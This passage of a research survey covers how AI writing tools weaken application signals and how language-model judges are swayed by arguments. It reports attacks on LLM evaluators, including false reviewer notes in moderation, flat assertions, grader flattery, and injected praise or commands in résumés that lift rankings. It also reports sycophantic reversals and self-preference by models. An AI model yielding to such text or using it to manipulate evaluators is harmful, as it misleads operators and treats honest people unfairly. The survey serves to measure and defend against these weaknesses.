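In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m and the variances of η and γ are all 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated. With the best choice of β₀, the average squared error is

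(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between agents, and the second is the error from responding to differences in gaming.

| How the decision maker chooses β | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the measure | 0 | 1 |
| Trusts data collected before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1 |
| Re-estimates until the rule fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
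| Commits to the best rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The third rule is an equilibrium because it makes the best use of the data that agents generate in response to it. A small reduction in β therefore adds almost no error from misusing the data, but it noticeably reduces gaming and makes the data more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed rule always responds less strongly than any equilibrium with a positive β. The committed rule also creates the same temptation as in the appeals example. With β at 0.59, agents game less, and a decision maker who analysed the new data would want to raise β to 0.74.

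The committed platform in the appeals example halves its response to a link. In Frankel and Kartik's model, when η and γ are uncorrelated, the reduction is at most about a fifth. Commitment can help much more when the people who game the measure are also the ones who deserve least. Frankel and Kartik mention sellers who buy fake reviews and also cut corners on their products. In an extreme case, the equilibrium is barely better than ignoring the measure, while the committed rule is nearly perfect.

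Competition can make underreacting impossible. A bank that gave credit scores less weight than they deserved would lose out to other banks, so Frankel and Kartik treat the equilibrium as a prediction of what happens in competitive markets. Employers competing for the same applicants face the same pressure, but a platform has no competitor in judging appeals against its own removals. The result can also reverse if the decision maker values the ability to game. A college, for example, may want students who are good at preparing for tests because its courses will require that skill.

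Frankel and Kartik also cite 2018 work by Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta on the benefits of noisy tests when agents can manipulate the result. Honouring about one link in three is a noisy test, because even a forger who produces a perfect link will probably fail.

### Proposals on Freelancer.com

The best evidence of what happens when a written signal becomes easy to produce comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs such as building a website. Workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a proposal from the job description with one click. Employers cannot see who has used it.

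Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million proposals. They used a language model to score, on a scale from 0 to 18, all the proposals from before ChatGPT and a large sample of later ones. The scoring gave most weight to signs that the worker had read and understood the job description. They measured effort as the time between opening the job description and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

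In the earlier period, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it tended to score higher, and workers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. A proposal one standard deviation better than average raised the worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers rewarded tailoring to the job but showed no detectable preference for general qualities such as correct English, which a worker can copy from one application to the next. They were therefore unlikely to be rewarding good writing for its own sake.

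By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower, and a high score no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the earlier data and then simulated the market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, because workers could compete only on price and the more able ones tended to have higher costs. Employers gained slightly, by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers. The simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, but the $15 suggests that they still learned something from them in the real market.

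Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the tool's introduction more directly, using data on 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job description, and compared workers with and without access to the tool. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written the least tailored proposals benefited most from access.

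Employers soon relied less on tailoring. After the tool's introduction, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private contact from an employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change appeared within the first month and was larger among employers who had hired on the platform before. Employers also gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to contact.

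Workers who did not use the tool also lost some of the benefit of their effort. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the other proposals may have been written with ChatGPT, whose use the platform could not observe. But an employer who cannot tell how a worker produced a good proposal has to discount all good proposals, including those that took an hour to write.

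Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed. Galdin and Silbert's simulation also predicts little change in the share of jobs filled, a fall of only 1.5%. Its large effects are on which workers get the jobs, which a count of filled jobs does not measure. The simulation's predicted 5% fall in wages is harder to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' results, although proposals still carried some information during the months they studied.

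Reputation may also be a poor replacement for the proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Newcomers have little reputation, and 84% of the workers in the later sample had never been hired on the platform.

### Experiments with letters and pitches

Platform data cannot separate the effect of a writing tool from everything else that changed in 2023, but experiments can, on a smaller scale. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. Half could use the free version of ChatGPT available in spring 2024. Two recruiters from the company, who did not know about the experiment, then graded each letter.

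ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, which was borderline statistically significant. The effect was 0.32 near the bottom of the grade range and shrank towards the top, so the letters became more alike. The clearest gains were in the opening and closing paragraphs. Recruiters' interest in an interview depended most on the letter's clarity and on the passage about the applicant's motivation, and ChatGPT did not significantly improve either. It removed more than a third of the language errors but made the letters harder to read by using longer words. The chance of an interview did not rise detectably, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Students today have much stronger models, which may write better about motivation.

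In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Some recruiters knew which letters had been written with ChatGPT's help, and the others knew only that some had. Knowing made no difference on average, but it made recruiters grade the best unassisted letters higher and more willing to invite their writers. Recruiters who weren't told could identify the assisted letters no better than chance. Using a model based on their results, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that the resulting loss of efficiency in matching workers to jobs is at most 0.8%.

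Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, directly measured whether readers could still recognise expertise when writers used ChatGPT. They recruited 343 people with experience in one field of a pair, either data science and management consulting or retail and education start-ups. Each person wrote a pitch for both fields in their pair, then revised both pitches with ChatGPT. The 801 evaluators, who had hiring or investing experience in the relevant field, estimated the probability that each writer was an expert. They knew whether ChatGPT had helped.

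With ChatGPT, ratings of the pitches rose by about 4% and varied less. The evaluators' average estimate of the chance that a pitch came from an expert stayed at 45%, but they found it harder to tell who the experts were. Cowgill and colleagues put the increase in errors at 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The effect is not very secure, because it shows up in the evaluators' uncertainty and in the logarithm of the squared error, but the squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the evaluators were overconfident even without ChatGPT. The assisted pitches were always second drafts, so some of the improvement may come from revision alone.

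Evaluators were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research when ChatGPT had helped with a pitch. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly turned to reputation. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Vaccari's model includes this kind of evidence, such as a supervised work trial, which AI cannot easily replace. In that model, strong applicants who want to stand out with the least effort rely on the trial first, and use the letter only when the trial is too short to deter imitation. But a longer trial can leave the employer learning less than before, because the company selling the writing tool may respond by changing its product and prices to serve weaker applicants.

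### Whose writing improves most

Cowgill and colleagues' model explains how the same tool can make screening either worse or better. The quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, gain from AI and luck. Readers know how these vary in the population but see only the total. Everyone chooses the same effort, so readers can allow for it. Their average squared error is then

σ²(1 − ρ²),

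where σ² is the variance of expertise and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch.

Suppose that expertise and luck each have variance 1, and that the gain from AI has variance 2. Without AI, the average error is 0.5. With AI, it is

1 − (1 + c)²/(4 + 2c),

where c is the covariance between expertise and the gain from AI. It is positive if experts' writing tends to improve more than novices' and negative if novices' improves more.

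| Covariance c | Average error with AI | Effect on screening |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.92 | Much worse |
| 0 | 0.75 | Worse |
| 0.62 | 0.50 | None |
| 1 | 0.33 | Better |

Screening gets worse even when experts and novices gain equally on average, because some people gain more than others and the reader cannot tell who they are. It can improve only if experts gain much more than novices or, in theory, if novices gain so much that a poor pitch becomes a sign of expertise. Cowgill and colleagues doubt that the second case happens often.

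In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, the covariance was slightly negative overall (−0.012), but it was −0.034 for writers from English-speaking countries and +0.056 for the others. They suggest that people working in a second language need to know the field's vocabulary to get much out of ChatGPT, so the experts among them benefit more. Errors, measured by the logarithm of the squared error, rose by about 17% for writers from English-speaking countries and fell by about as much for the rest. The other measure, the evaluators' uncertainty, showed no significant difference between the groups, so the fall in errors needs confirming.

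The two studies in which weaker writers gained most, on Freelancer.com and in the Netherlands, do not by themselves prove that screening got worse, because they classified people by how well they wrote, and a good programmer may write bad proposals. If a tool mainly helps able people who write badly, it removes a misleading difference between applicants. The stronger evidence from Freelancer.com is that good proposals stopped predicting successful work, which suggests that the tool's benefits did not go mainly to the most able workers.

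The effect of language models on appeals depends on the same question. Suppose a platform restores posts whose authors give a detailed and coherent account of the exchange they were quoting. Before language models, half of the 300 honest authors succeed, as do 10% of the 700 others, for a payoff of 150 − 70 = 80. If models raise these shares to 80% and 20%, the payoff rises to 100, but if they raise them to 80% and 40%, it falls to −40, as calculated earlier. Honest authors gain at least as many percentage points as the others in both cases, but there are more than twice as many others, so the platform benefits only if the others' success rate rises by less than three sevenths as much as that of honest authors. None of these studies measured those shares for appeals.

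The readers in these studies were also people, who could adjust their judgement when good writing became easy to produce. Employers on Freelancer.com did so within a month. A language model that reads appeals may not give polished writing less weight unless its operator tells it to, and it may even favour such writing. Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the Dutch students' letters by the recruiters' criteria, without telling it which ones it had helped to write. It consistently gave higher scores to the letters it had helped with.

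## How far arguments move language models

A rational reader considers who else could have sent the same message. In the appeals example, this is why an unsupported claim of quoting doesn't help an author and why a missing link counts against the author. A language model may judge an appeal without taking this into account. If it accepts the most convincing account of a post, an author can change its decision without adding any facts.

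### Persuading with facts the reader already has

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who can neither add facts nor hide them, and can only offer an interpretation. An interpretation m gives the probability π of the known facts h under each possible truth ω. The reader has a prior μ₀, which is the probability it gave each truth before considering the facts, and a default interpretation d of its own. It adopts the persuader's interpretation if that makes the facts at least as likely as the default does:

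Pr(h | m) ≥ Pr(h | d), where Pr(h | m) = Σ μ₀(ω) π(h | ω, m), summed over all ω.

The reader then updates its beliefs as if m were true.

In their opening example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor assumes that all five had the same chance of success and that, before seeing the record, every value of that chance was equally likely. This gives the next company a 4/7 chance of success, or 57%. A persuader then suggests that the chance changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 4/5, or 80%. The investor accepts this because the record is more likely under the persuader's story (probability 1/12) than under the original assumption (1/60). The original assumption is true, however. The persuader chose the story after seeing the record, and when a record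 owes much to chance, some false story will often fit it better than the truth.

The same thing can happen with appeals. Suppose that 460 of the 1,000 authors have no earlier violations, including 180 of the 300 whose posts are permitted and 280 of the 700 whose posts are not. A clean record raises the probability that a post is permitted from 30% to 180/460, or 39%, which is still too low for the platform to restore the post. An author with a clean record argues that everyone who quotes abuse to condemn it has a clean record, while only 160 of the 700 others do. This is false, but it also predicts 460 clean records, so it fits as well as the truth does. A classifier that judges interpretations only by fit will accept the argument, put the probability at 300/460, or 65%, and restore the post. All 460 authors with clean records can make the same argument, and the platform's payoff is then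 180 − 280 = −100. A rational reader would never get less than 0, because it could always restore nothing.

There is a limit to what an interpretation can achieve. If the author claimed that only people with permitted posts had clean records, this would predict 300 clean records instead of 460, and the classifier would reject it as too good to be true. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that no interpretation can raise the reader's belief in any truth ω above

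μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | d).

In the example this limit is 0.3/0.46, or 65%, so the author has already reached it. If 700 of the 1,000 authors had clean records, the limit would be 0.3/0.7, or 43%, and no interpretation of a clean record could get a post restored. An author can therefore persuade the reader more with unusual facts than with common ones. More information doesn't necessarily protect the reader, because a long and ambiguous record can be interpreted in more ways. In an extension by Aina, the persuader must offer interpretations without knowing what the reader will observe, much like an author who cannot see what the platform has on file.

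The theory assumes that readers do not think of new interpretations themselves and do not allow for the persuader's motives. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider this broadly realistic for people, and find that their main results still hold if readers demand a better fit from more biased persuaders. Language models may choose between interpretations in this way, but that is only an inference. The theory does show that a classifier can reason correctly from each interpretation and still make a serious mistake in choosing one.

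### Why arguments are hard to find and easy to accept

If the facts are already available, a reader could in principle work out every interpretation without help. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a reason why readers don't. Suppose a persuader has N facts and wants a reader to believe a claim E with probability at least p. The problem is to decide whether some selection R of the facts achieves this:

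P(E | R) ≥ p.

An interpretation can work in the same way, by telling the reader which of the known facts to take into account.

Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given selection is persuasive, but no efficient method can always find one unless P = NP. With 20 facts there are more than a million selections. Considering the facts one at a time may not help, because each can change the meaning of the others. For example, five posts that repeat the same insult look bad until the reader learns that each was a complaint about a different person who had used it. The proof shows that a fast method for persuasion would also solve the exact cover problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a given collection can cover every item exactly once.

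This result is about the worst case, and some persuasion is easy. If each fact raises or lowers the reader's estimate by a fixed amount, the persuader can pick the ones that raise it. The check also establishes only that the selected facts support the claim. It does not account for the facts the persuader left out, which a sceptical reader would wonder about.

An operator should not rely on persuasive arguments being hard to find. Persuasion has traditionally taken a lot of skilled human work, as in law and advertising, but language models can now do much of that work.

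### Measuring both rates

A classifier's susceptibility is how often unsound arguments change its decisions, compared with how often sound ones do. In the appeals example, the classifier reads the arguments and restores a fraction *a* of the 300 permitted posts and a fraction *b* of the 700 violations. Reading the arguments reduces the total number of errors only if 300*a* exceeds 700*b*.

Neither rate is informative alone, unless b is very high. A low b may mean that the classifier recognises bad arguments, or that it ignores all arguments, in which case a is low too and honest authors gain nothing by appealing. A high a may mean that the classifier accepts every argument. Once b passes 3/7, or about 43%, the platform loses by reading appeals even if a is 100%.

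Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured both rates in a study of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. They put multiple-choice questions on everyday, logical, medical and academic subjects to eight models: DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. They then challenged each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. In roughly half the cases the first answer was right and the challenge wrong, and in the rest the reverse was true.

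In the appeals example, the platform first removed every post. Removal was wrong for the permitted posts and right for the violations, so a corresponds to the acceptance rate for correct challenges and b to the rate for wrong ones. The table gives the averages of these rates over the eight models and the payoff they would produce.

| How the model received the challenge | Correct challenges accepted (a) | Wrong challenges accepted (b) | 300a − 700b |
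|---|---|---|---|
| Beside its own answer, as a choice between two | 55.6% | 31.0% | −50 |
| As a follow-up, with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | −117 |
| As a follow-up, with half the reasoning left out | 51.9% | 34.3% | −84 |
| As a follow-up, formally worded, answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | −20 |
| As a follow-up, casually expressing doubt and giving an answer | 64.5% | 42.5% | −104 |
| As a follow-up, flatly asserting an answer | 92.9% | 75.7% | −251 |

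In every row, the models accepted correct challenges more often than wrong ones. When the two are equally common, as they roughly were in the study, every kind of challenge improves accuracy. But in the appeals example there are 700 wrong challenges for every 300 correct ones, and every kind lowers accuracy. A platform therefore needs to know what share of its appeals are unfounded, as well as how its model responds to appeals.

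Some individual models would pass the test. When GPT-4.1 chose between two answers side by side, it accepted 39.7% of correct challenges and 13.4% of wrong ones, for a payoff of about 25. When the same challenges came as follow-ups with full reasoning, those rates rose to 49.0% and 23.5%, and the payoff fell to about −18. Of the eight models, all except GPT-4o mini accepted an argument more often as a follow-up than in a side-by-side comparison. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 80.3% of wrong follow-ups and 43.4% of wrong answers in a comparison.

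These payoffs are only illustrations. The wrong challenges were mistakes by other models, and an author who set out to mislead might be more persuasive. The questions also had answers that a model could work out, whereas a platform often cannot tell what an author meant.

### Good reasons and mere insistence

A classifier that is open to good reasons should respond to an argument's content. Kim and Khashabi found some sign of this. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade the reasoning in 319 of the exchanges on a 25-point scale. The challenger's reasoning scored on average 0.9 points higher than the model's own when the model gave in, and 2.6 points lower when it did not.

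But reasons helped wrong challengers almost as much as right ones. Adding full reasoning to a formally worded answer raised acceptance by 35 percentage points when the challenge was correct and by 29 when it was wrong. Wording made an even larger difference. Without any reasons, the models accepted 24% of formal challenges and 84.5% of flat assertions, so better reasons cannot explain the 60-point difference. The formal version also asked the model to weigh the answer against its own analysis, which may have encouraged it to keep its original answer.

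*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) found that language model judges often reversed their decisions when challenged, including decisions that agreed with human preferences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose the better of two chatbot replies in 100 pairs. They changed 2 of their 200 decisions when asked the same question again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. When a challenge argued for the reply they had rejected, they changed 49%, and 74% if the challenge said that experts disagreed with them. In the 86 pairs for which human preferences were available, the judges reversed 45% of the decisions that had agreed with those preferences and 54% of those that had not. In the appeals example, rates of 54% and 45% give a payoff of 162 − 315 = −153.

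In a second test, the challenge favoured one of the two replies regardless of what the judge had chosen, so it often supported the judge's own decision. The judges changed 19.4% of their decisions, but their final choices matched the favoured reply no more often than after a neutral request. Reversals therefore went against the challenger's advice about as often as they followed it. The judges seem to have treated any challenge as a sign that they had been wrong. This would still help someone appealing a removal, because any reversal restores the post. An operator could not have identified the vulnerable decisions by asking the judges how sure they were, because their stated confidence was always at least 70 out of 100.

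Persuasion that gives no reason has a smaller effect. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as graders, including GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Qwen and Llama. The models scored deliberately flawed solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5. Some solutions came with remarks that flattered the grader, pleaded hardship or effort, claimed the approval of experts or of a majority, or appealed to the grader's values or earlier grades. These remarks don't affect whether a solution is correct, so any increase in the score is deference to them.

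The most effective remarks were claims that a high score would be consistent with the grader's earlier judgements. Among the four judges with the most detailed results, these raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set. Where the score rose, the average increase was 3.55%, and the largest was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. An increase of that size matters mainly to a solution close to the pass mark. Pleas for pity raised scores in only 7 of 24 combinations, and GPT-4o gave lower scores in 28 of its 42 tests with added remarks. The more serious problem may be that these judges gave the flawed solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 without any added remarks, although some of the solutions may have deserved partial credit.

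Hwang and colleagues also combined two kinds of remark, which raised one model's scores by up to 10.6%. Every solution in the study contained errors, so the results are evidence only about b. They cannot show whether a judge that resisted these remarks would also have ignored a valid explanation.

### Overturning moderation decisions

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the appeals example. The study used two collections of human-labelled posts, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (44,671 posts) and the Implicit Hate Corpus (19,133 posts), which focuses on hatred that depends on context. A language model first judged whether a post was hateful. It then judged the post again after receiving a note, supposedly from a trained human reviewer, that argued for the wrong verdict.

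The notes came in four versions. One only stated that the reviewer disagreed, another added a reason specific to the post, a third proposed a different rule for what counts as hateful, and the last included both the reason and the rule. The table shows the effect of the last version on the first collection. Since the note always supports the wrong verdict, a model that always followed it would have an accuracy of zero.

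| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct verdicts lost on hateful posts | Correct verdicts lost on harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 63.4% | 28% | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% | 51.6% | 28% | 51% |
| Claude-4.5 | 85.6% | 37.6% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 45.1% | 8% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 22.3% | 55% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 4.2% | 99% | 89% |

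The first three models had nearly the same accuracy before the note but very different accuracy after it, so a platform cannot judge a model's susceptibility from its ordinary accuracy. On the second collection, accuracy after the note was even lower for every model except Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.1 fell from 76.2% to 52.7%, and Claude-4.5 fell from 74.8% to 21.1%.

Most of the models were easier to persuade to label a harmless post hateful than to label a hateful post harmless. On the second collection, accuracy on harmless posts fell by an average of 69.7% for GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B, while accuracy on hateful posts fell by 23.1%. Llama-3.1-8B was easier to persuade in the other direction. The risk of labelling harmless posts hateful arises mainly when users report other people's content. In an appeal against a removal, the risk is that the model labels a hateful post harmless,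 so b corresponds to the fourth column of the table. For Claude-4.5, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, that figure is above 43%, so no value of a could make such arguments worth reading in the appeals example. For GPT-5.1, a would have to be above 65%.

Comparing versions of the note also helps to separate deference from openness to reasons. When the note said only that a reviewer disagreed, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the first collection fell by about 3 points, to 80.5%. It fell to 71.3% when the note gave a reason and to 72.2% when it gave a different rule. GPT-5.1 was therefore responding mostly to the arguments, although they were misleading. Claude-4.5's accuracy fell to 41.8% on the bare statement of disagreement but only to 49.1% when the note included a reason, so adding a reason made the note less effective.

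Gemini-2.5 was most vulnerable to a change of rule, which alone reduced its accuracy to 43.7%. This resembles an applicant trying to get a job requirement waived. The models had only a one-sentence definition of hateful text, and a detailed policy might leave less room for such changes.

Lu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B notes that argued for the correct verdict. On the first collection, the fullest version of these notes corrected about 89% of Qwen3-8B's initially wrong verdicts and 78% of Gemma4-E4B's. The misleading versions overturned about 71% and 42% of their initially correct verdicts, respectively. Both models therefore distinguished somewhat between good and bad advice.

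These rates combine both kinds of correction, but an appeal depends only on corrections from hateful to harmless. Gemma4-E4B seems to rarely withdraw a verdict of hateful, whether or not the verdict is right. It looks very robust in the table because it lost only 8% of its correct verdicts on hateful posts, but on the second collection it also wrongly classified 29% of harmless posts as hateful, and the honest notes corrected fewer than one in seven of these mistakes. With its rates on that collection, the platform would restore at most 41 of the 300 permitted posts and 28 of the 700 violations. The payoff would be positive, but most honest authors would gain nothing by appealing.

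All these notes were presented as coming from a reviewer, not from the post's author. A classifier has good reason to trust a trained reviewer, so part of the damage comes from the false credential rather than from susceptibility to arguments. The same argument signed by the author might have less effect. A platform can stop outsiders from posing as reviewers by controlling who can write in that part of the prompt, but an appeals procedure has to let authors write something.

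### Text in the evaluator's own style

A text can also influence a classifier through its style, without seeming to argue. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They had language models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of it. A model then compared two summaries of the same candidate, one by a person and one by itself, and chose the stronger. Because the candidate was the same, qualifications gave the model no reason to prefer either summary.

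Xu and colleagues measured *self-preference* as the probability that a model chooses its own text minus the probability that it chooses the other text. After adjusting for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, they found self-preference of between 67% and 82% for the five largest models. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary in 91% of otherwise comparable pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B also tended to choose their own summaries when human annotators had preferred the ones written by people.

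The models may have been favouring machine writing in general more than their own writing in particular. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When Xu and colleagues used the annotators' judgements as the standard of quality, none of the three models had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. The ChatGPT grader in the experiment with Dutch students, which favoured letters that ChatGPT had helped to write, may also have preferred machine writing in general.

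To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each round, the screening model chose four of ten summaries for interviews. People had written five of them, and the model had written the other five for the same candidates. The model's own summaries were between 23% and 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest differences in fields such as sales and accounting. Applicants can get this advantage whether or not they are qualified, so it doesn't help the employer judge them. It would largely disappear if everyone used the same tool, but until then it works against people who write their own applications. An author might benefit in the same way by having a copy of the moderator's model write an appeal.

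### Whether size, instructions or training help

Findings differ on whether more capable models are harder to sway. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, GPT-4.1 accepted 23.5% of wrong challenges that included full reasoning, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano accepted 66.5%. But Hwang and colleagues found that persuasive remarks worked more often on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than on the 8-billion-parameter version. Xu and colleagues also found stronger self-preference in larger models.

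Lu and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3.5. From the smallest to the largest, initial accuracy on the first collection rose from 64.8% to 78.8%, but accuracy after the fullest misleading note fell from 42.6% to 19.6%. However, the smallest model scored higher after the note because it labeled nearly everything hateful. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.1, Claude-4.5 and Qwen3.5, are already behind the best now available. Since neither size nor initial accuracy reliably predicts susceptibility, an operator has to measure both rates again for each new model.

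Telling a model to resist persuasion helps in some cases more than others. Hwang and colleagues instructed one judge to ignore attempts to win a higher score, which reduced the effect of some kinds of persuasive remark but not others. Asking it to reason step by step before scoring tended to increase the effect, because it incorporated the remarks into its reasoning. In the moderation study, asking for a fresh judgement based only on the post raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first collection from 22.3% to 44.3%, but raised Gemma4-E4B's by less than 3 points. An instruction to ignore who or what had written a summary reduced Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%.

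Some defences improve one measure by making the model worse in another way. Lu and colleagues put a second reviewer's note, which argued for the correct verdict, before the misleading note. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first collection rose from 22.3% to 53.7%, but this was because the model judged almost every post hateful. It was right about 99.8% of the hateful posts and 7.6% of the harmless ones. A platform also couldn't write such notes without already knowing the correct verdicts.

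Xu and colleagues reduced self-preference to between 23% and 30% by letting two very small models vote alongside the main one. The small models had little or no self-preference, but they may also be poor judges of résumés, so some of the reduction may come from more random votes.

Further training had the largest effect. After Lu and colleagues trained three small models on examples of misleading notes, the models' accuracy on the first collection stayed at 85% to 86% with such notes, compared with about 87% without them. The training had also taught the models to judge the posts better, so a model that had learned to ignore every note would have done just as well on this test. To find out whether the trained models ignore all notes or only misleading ones, an operator would have to give them honest notes about verdicts they had got wrong.

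## Several parties arguing at once

Most of the experiments on susceptibility gave the language model only one party's argument, but hiring and moderation often involve several parties. Applicants for the same job are *rivals*, who each argue for themselves, usually without seeing what the others have written. An author who wants a post restored and a user who reported it are *opponents*, who argue about the same case and so can point out flaws in each other's claims.

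### When one applicant's gaming affects the others

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, parents who buy books to impress a school have no effect on other applicants. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, point out that books would not stay cheap if every parent bought them. Similarly, a university might overlook one false claim to be top of the class, but investigate if many applicants from the same school made it. An effect that one agent's action has on others is an *externality*. Hossain and colleagues subtract it from the agent's payoff:

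f(x′ᵢ)g(xᵢ) − c(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) − Σ t(xᵢ, x′ᵢ, xⱼ, x′ⱼ), summed over all other agents j.

Here f is a score rather than a yes or no, g is the value to agent i of each unit of score, and t is the harm that agent j's behaviour does to agent i.

Each agent's best response now depends on what the others do. For every rule it might announce, the decision maker has to predict an equilibrium among the agents, which is difficult if there are several. Hossain and colleagues prove that there is exactly one under these conditions:

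- The cost of changing features grows with the square of the distance.
- Any two agents harm each other equally.
- The total harm to each agent is a smooth, convex function of everyone's changes, which roughly means that it never grows more slowly as the changes get larger.

When harms are equal, a single function, called a *potential*, rises by exactly as much as an agent gains whenever that agent alone changes its behaviour. The other conditions give the potential a single peak, which is the equilibrium. The peak is unique as long as the sum of all costs and harms is strictly convex, even if the harms alone are not.

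For example, suppose two applicants exaggerate their scores by m₁ and m₂, each between 0 and 1. Applicant i's payoff is mᵢ − mᵢ² − βm₁m₂, where the last term is the harm from an audit becoming more likely when both exaggerate. If β is 1, the only equilibrium is for each to exaggerate by 1/3, compared with 1/2 if the other's exaggeration had no effect. If β is 3, both may exaggerate by 1/5, but there are also equilibria in which one exaggerates by 1/2 and the other is honest. The employer then cannot tell from its own rule whose score to discount.

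When the equilibrium is unique, the decision maker can learn a classifier from examples. Each example is a group of agents with their true features and correct labels, and groups may differ in size. Hossain and colleagues prove that, given enough groups, the linear classifier with the lowest loss on the examples will probably do almost as well on new groups as the best linear classifier. The decision maker needs more groups if there are more features or if small changes to the classifier shift the equilibrium sharply. Finding the classifier with the lowest loss can still be hard because the problem is generally not convex. The decision maker must also know the costs and harms in advance.

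The model does not cover contests for a limited number of places. An agent's score depends only on its own features, and other agents affect only the burden or harm it bears. On a shortlist, one applicant's text can directly lower another's rank.

### Self-promotion in a pool of ten

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such a contest by asking GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job that required five years of experience. In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In a mixed pool, half had five years and half had ten. The résumés followed the same template and appeared in random order.

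Baxi and colleagues then added a sentence to one résumé, either praise ("This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate") or a command to rate the candidate above all the others, whatever the résumé contained. Neither sentence added a qualification. The table shows how many places the candidate rose on average over 100 rounds and, in brackets, how often the candidate rose at all.

| Candidate with the added text | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
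|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Ten years, mixed pool | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Five years, mixed pool | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Ten equal candidates have an average starting place of 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. One sentence of praise therefore moved a candidate almost to the top of DeepSeek's ranking. This doesn't harm the employer if the candidates really are equal, but it is unfair to the other nine.

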